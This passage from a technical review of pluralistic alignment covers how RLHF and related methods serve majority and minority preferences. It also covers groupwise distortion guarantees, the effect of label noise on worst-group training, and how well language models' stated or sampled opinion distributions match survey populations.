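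This suggests collecting comparisons between the reference policy's own answers as a practical remedy. It also weakens the claim that disagreement alone makes RLHF fail, since *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Other improvements may still be possible, because *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that at RLHF's solution the welfare effects of small changes need only cancel on average across the sources of training data. If the sources had the weights that maximise welfare, each effect would be zero.

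The defence concerns average utility, not representation. In the original 80–20 example, always answering A has a distortion of 1, the best possible, while the proportional policy has a distortion of 1.18 and the worst-group policy 1.6. A policy can therefore maximise average utility and still show preference collapse.

### A guarantee for every group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids part of this conflict by letting the policy depend on who is asking. If group membership is visible in the 80–20 example, the policy can give each person their preferred answer. Average utility is then 1, compared with 0.8 for the best policy that treats everyone alike.

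This is easy when groups do not overlap, since a developer can train on each one separately. But a person may be young, a parent and a coffee expert, and $K$ overlapping groups can form up to $2^K$ combinations. Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps only one distribution over answers per group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the distributions for their groups, and each comparison updates all of those distributions. The final policy averages the policies from all training rounds.

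As data accumulate, every group's distortion bound approaches the limit that NLHF attains for the whole population. Each group's distortion is measured against the best fixed distribution for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows giving it every time, the bound approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and inversely with the smallest group's share of the population.

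The main test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. It simulated one comparison per person in the training set and used six overlapping groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" from the viewpoints of 16 personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group when choices always follow the ratings.

| Method | Coffee, human ratings | Answers, simulated ratings |
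|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The coffee result shows how training for a whole population can hurt its subgroups, since both population-wide methods did worse than random choice for the worst-served group. GLHF's advantage over random choice also looks small in this result, partly because the KL limit kept any coffee's share below about 73%.

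The theorem does not explain these results. Its distortion bound is infinite when choices always follow the ratings. Even with noisy choices, the bound on how far another policy could beat GLHF is about 0.85 for the whole coffee population at 95% confidence, and above 1, the largest gap possible, for a group making up one-fifth of that population. The measured gains persisted with noisy choices. At $b=4$, the worst-group distortion for coffee was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

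GLHF needs each user's group memberships during both training and use. It also serves each group without showing it what other groups think, so a member of the majority in the 80–20 example would never see answer B.

### Small groups and noisy labels

Worst-case training can give a few people, or a few mistakes, great influence. The worst-group policy in the 80–20 example answers B half the time, and it would do the same if only 1% of people wanted B. A less extreme objective reduces the problem but does not remove it. At $c=-5$, the value that Ding and colleagues use in their main experiments, a group of 1% would get 32% of the answers. They also prove that, if there is a unique best result for the worst-off person, the weights no longer affect the solution once $c$ is negative enough. A developer who distrusts a group could not then reduce its influence by lowering its weight.

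Label errors are a greater danger because they resemble minority views. If a policy correctly predicts a 90% preference for A, a label for B has a much higher loss than a label for A, and with $\tau=0.1$ KLDPO gives it about 3.5 billion ($9^{10}$) times the weight. If the 20% who chose B in the earlier calculation had misread the question, a policy trained with KLDPO would still give their answer 22% of the time. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the limits of robust DPO, along with a loss of average utility and transport costs that do not match human ideas of similarity. Unlike KLDPO, methods designed for noisy labels try to reduce the influence of suspect examples.

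Knowing the groups is not enough to solve this. Suppose one group always prefers A, and a second, however small, labels at random. The random group's DPO loss is lowest when the policy equals the reference policy, and any training towards A raises it. Minimising the worst group's loss therefore keeps the policy from moving towards A on that question. Estimating the groups from the data carries a similar risk, because unreliable annotators could form their own group.

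A better rule compares each group's loss with the lowest loss that group could have. In this example, training would then settle on a predicted preference of 80% for A. GLHF's benchmark has a similar advantage, because people who are indifferent between the answers lose nothing under any policy and so do not prevent the policy from serving others better.

Neither correction stops people from exaggerating. Zhong and colleagues cite work showing that such methods, including their own welfare rules, can reward false reports. The guarantees they prove assume honest feedback. The case for worst-group training is strongest when a small group faces serious harm that developers can verify independently, as with the low-income students who need to hear about Pell Grants. It is much weaker when the only evidence of a group's interests is a few comparisons that disagree with everyone else's.

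## Choosing the target population and measuring the match

Before a developer can match a distribution of opinion, someone has to decide whose opinions count, on which questions, and what the model should do with them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey 70 works and argue that researchers often confuse these decisions. Wu and Bodhwani separate the kind of pluralism a developer wants (Overton, steerable or distributional) from the people whose judgments define success (a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup). One national survey can supply several targets, such as the national average, the answers of people under 30 and the answers of women under 30, and a model that matches one may not match the others.

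### Describing opinion and deciding how to answer

A survey can establish that 60% of a country supports a policy, but whether an assistant should support the policy in 60% of its answers is a judgment about how the assistant ought to behave. Wu and Bodhwani likewise distinguish a model that estimates public opinion, which should preserve the measured shares, from a tool for public deliberation, which may intentionally give more room to neglected arguments.

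The case for mirroring a population is strongest when the aim is to describe it. Sorensen and colleagues recommend mirroring for simulating populations, piloting surveys and studying the internet as a record of culture. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be inaccurate in all of these uses. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity, which would include assistants. An assistant that talks to millions of people and always takes the majority's side could make minority views harder to find.

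Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a proportional model repeats a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. They suggest matching shares only within a set of reasonable answers. If three answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and the developer rules out the first, the other two get 60% and 40%. This prevents the harm, but the model no longer matches the population, and the developer has overruled the population's most common view.

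This definition of a reasonable answer includes any answer that a significant part of the population accepts. On factual questions, a widespread misconception could therefore qualify unless the developer also checks the evidence.

Mirroring also makes a model inconsistent. If answers are split 60–40, a user who asks the same question twice gets different answers 48% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control, as in customer support. Wu and Bodhwani add that matching a population well does not make an answer appropriate for any particular user.

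It isn't clear whether a general assistant should mirror its users, the citizens of each user's country or everyone in the world. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem without settling it, and note that for many open-ended requests nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

Some of these objections are much weaker if the assistant reports how opinion is divided instead of sampling one view for each answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model presenting several views could also state how much support each one has. Every user then gets the same answer, and the survey is used only to describe opinion. For most contested questions this seems better than sampling a view at random, although sampling still suits simulations and some creative work.

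### A target for many prompts at once

Dierking and colleagues propose a target that doesn't require a model to contradict itself. In their method, stance-distribution matching, the developer chooses how often answers should fall at each point between two opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. One language model identifies the prompts that involve a choice between the two values, and another rates each answer from 1 to 7. Training then pools the ratings from all these prompts and compares their distribution with the target.

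When prompts are pooled, a policy could match a 50–50 target without ever giving both views on the same question. For example, it could take the individualist side on every question about work and the collectivist side on every question about family.

Their theory treats each prompt separately. Let $q(s)$ be the target share of stance $s$, $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)$ its share under ordinary RLHF, and $\lambda$ the weight of a penalty for missing the target. The optimal share is then

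$$p^*(s)\ \propto\ p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

(The paper uses the inverses of $\beta$ and $\lambda$.) In the earlier 60–40 example with $\beta=0.1$, a 60–40 target lowers the majority's share from 98.3% to 90.3% at $\lambda=0.1$ and to 67.6% at $\lambda=1$. The relative probabilities of answers that express the same stance do not change, so the method applies the target to groups of answers with the same meaning. Most proportional objectives do not do this.

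In a preliminary test on a Llama-3 model, Dierking and colleagues rewarded one value and set a target for a second. The model moved towards the rewarded value, and its stances on the second value came closer to the target.

### Errors that cancel in the total

If a population consists of two equally large groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A, the population as a whole splits 50–50. A model that predicts 50–50 for both groups matches the total perfectly, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.3. Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme example, in which the model swaps the two groups' preferences. It still matches the total, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

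The distance can also be small when the model leaves out a view entirely. If people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, the total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking rare answers separately and reporting results for each group alongside the total.

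### Sampling error in the target

Results for smaller groups are less certain because they come from fewer people. If a population truly splits $p$ to $1-p$ and $n$ people answer, the observed share differs from $p$ by an average of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy. For a 60–40 split, the average errors are:

| Respondents | Average error |
|---|---|
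| 25 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

Dividing a survey of 1,000 people evenly by two sexes, four age bands and five religions leaves only 25 people in each cell. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion 50–50, even a perfect model would then appear to miss the share answering yes in each cell by about 0.08 on average.

Sampling the model adds its own error. If a perfect model answers 100 times and is compared with 100 respondents, the average gap is about 0.055. Averaging over many questions estimates the typical gap more precisely but does not bring it down to zero. Researchers can estimate the gap expected from sampling alone by comparing two random halves of the respondents and adjusting for the smaller samples.

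Surveying more people does not solve every problem. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the measured shares also depend on the wording and order of the answers, the date, the survey weights and, in comparisons between countries, the translation.

### Three ways to obtain a model's distribution

A researcher can read the probabilities that a model gives to the option letters, sample a series of answers, or ask the model to state percentages. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared these methods on US opinion questions, international surveys and new ratings of how likely people were to read each of 235 books. The models had to answer as a named group. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the group's real answers.

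| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Thirty answers in one output | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Both models did worse than a guess of equal shares when measured by token probabilities, but much better when measured by stated percentages. Part of the error for the thirty answers is unavoidable, because even thirty draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115.

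Ignorance of the groups was only part of the problem. When Meister and colleagues told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip, its token probabilities were still badly wrong. When the model produced thirty flips in one output, the results were much closer to the stated bias, perhaps because it could take its earlier flips into account. Thirty separate one-letter answers sampled at a temperature of 1 would follow the token probabilities.

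Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) later found the same gap in *Speak vs. Know*, which asked three open-weight models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from 66 countries and regions. For 37% of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. Using three other sets of questions and six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they also measured how evenly answers were spread, from 0 (one option gets everything) to 1 (all options are equal). People scored 0.75, token probabilities 0.32 and stated percentages 0.85. Token probabilities therefore made the models look far more certain than people, while stated percentages made them look slightly less certain.

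Flat estimates can match a population's opinions closely even when the model knows little about that population. Mongolia ranked second among the 66 countries and regions in similarity to OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being nearly evenly spread, so that an uninformed guess scores well.

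One proposal is to use a weighted average of the two distributions. On average, this raised agreement with the model's most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the total variation distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The combined distribution describes neither the model's behaviour nor its best estimate of opinion, so reporting both distributions seems more informative.

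The gap can be even wider when there are many possible answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared ways of asking a model about travel destinations. Repeated requests for a single destination gave almost no variety, while one request for a distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two results was 0.61 to 0.64.

Stated percentages are not always better than simulated answers. They tended to be more accurate for general-purpose models on nine tasks in *BehaviorBench* (2026). But Centaur-70B, which was trained on data from behavioural experiments, ranked second on simulated answers and last on stated percentages.

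Token probabilities also have practical problems. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes that many providers return only the most likely tokens, so the probabilities of some options may be missing. It also notes that a model may begin with "My answer is" instead of a letter. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) points out that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models often do not match their written answers.

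The right way to measure the match depends on the claim. Asking a model what percentage of a population holds each view tests whether it can describe that population. To find out which views users will encounter, researchers have to sample the model's complete answers to ordinary requests.

### Scores across many populations

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of opinions, moral choices, economic decisions and other judgments, with participants from more than 130 countries. Their score measures how much closer a prediction $Q$ is to the human distribution $P$ than equal shares $U$ are:

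$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

In practice, the denominator is averaged over each dataset, because it is zero when people split evenly. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction of equal shares scores about 0 on average. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Scores rose with model size and closely tracked results on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so the stronger models released since may well do better.

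More reasoning did not help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with a reasoning budget, and GPT-4.1 fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when told to reason step by step. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found a similar effect using an unpublished experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea. Models reproduced the average response to different promotions fairly well but missed the spread in how many packs people bought, and prompting them to reason explicitly made the match worse.

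Hu and colleagues also tested predictions for specific groups, using questions on which groups differed most. All five models in this comparison scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower for these groups than for the general population on the same questions. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and smallest for gender (1.2 points).

Stereotypes may explain some of these errors. In the book survey by Meister and colleagues, 25% of answers from models playing Democrats were "very likely" to read a book, compared with 12% of answers from real Democrats. Showing the models five real answer distributions from the group greatly reduced this gap.

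### What post-training does to a model's range

Early comparisons suggested that post-training moves models away from human distributions. Sorensen and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between models' answers and those of Americans on international survey questions. After post-training, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama-2-13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma-7B.

Hu and colleagues found that, across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed but lowered them where people were most divided. The comparison is weakened by a change in method, since the study used token probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the tuned ones. Some base models also scored about the same overall as a baseline that gives every answer an equal share. That baseline is almost correct when people are evenly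 divided, so a base model can score well on those questions even if its output carries no information about the population.

In creative writing, *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) found no significant difference between base and instruction-tuned models in how well their variety matched that of human writers. But the study compared two base models with two unrelated tuned ones, so the result is weak evidence of how tuning changes a given model.

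Dierking and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they trained the models themselves. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two answers each, one for each side of a cultural value. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested both copies on new questions. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 after supervised fine-tuning.

| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Follows instructions to take either side | Recognises which answer fits each side |
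|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After training towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The 50% follows from the design, since each value has one copy trained in each direction. A question counts in the middle column only if the model follows both instructions, so 0.9% means the model almost always chose the trained side, whichever side it was told to choose.

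The loss was much smaller in free text. When the models were told to take the untrained side, their scores fell from 6.3 to 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested view. The models could still argue for that view in their own words, so a user would notice a smaller loss than the multiple-choice result suggests.

A model with a narrow default can still be easy to steer. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, it chose the trained side by default almost every time at every penalty strength. With the strongest penalty, it still followed instructions to take either side on more than 80% of questions, compared with fewer than 25% with the weakest. Testing only its default answers would have missed this difference.

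They also trained reward models on mixed labels and used them for RLHF on Llama-3.1. With a very weak penalty, the policy chose the majority's side on 92% of questions when the labels were unanimous, 93% when they split 75–25 and 70% when they split 55–45. Sharpening therefore occurred even when labels disagreed substantially. However, each question had only one label, so the labels disagreed across questions, not between people judging the same question. Many of these policies also put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters, which makes the figures less reliable.

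The further training on recognition only taught the model to identify which view each answer expresses, but it restored steerability and left the default mostly in place. Dierking and colleagues take this as evidence that the two abilities are closely linked, though the two tasks also used very similar prompts. A replication with political survey questions fits this link less well, because training towards one group's views lowered steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.
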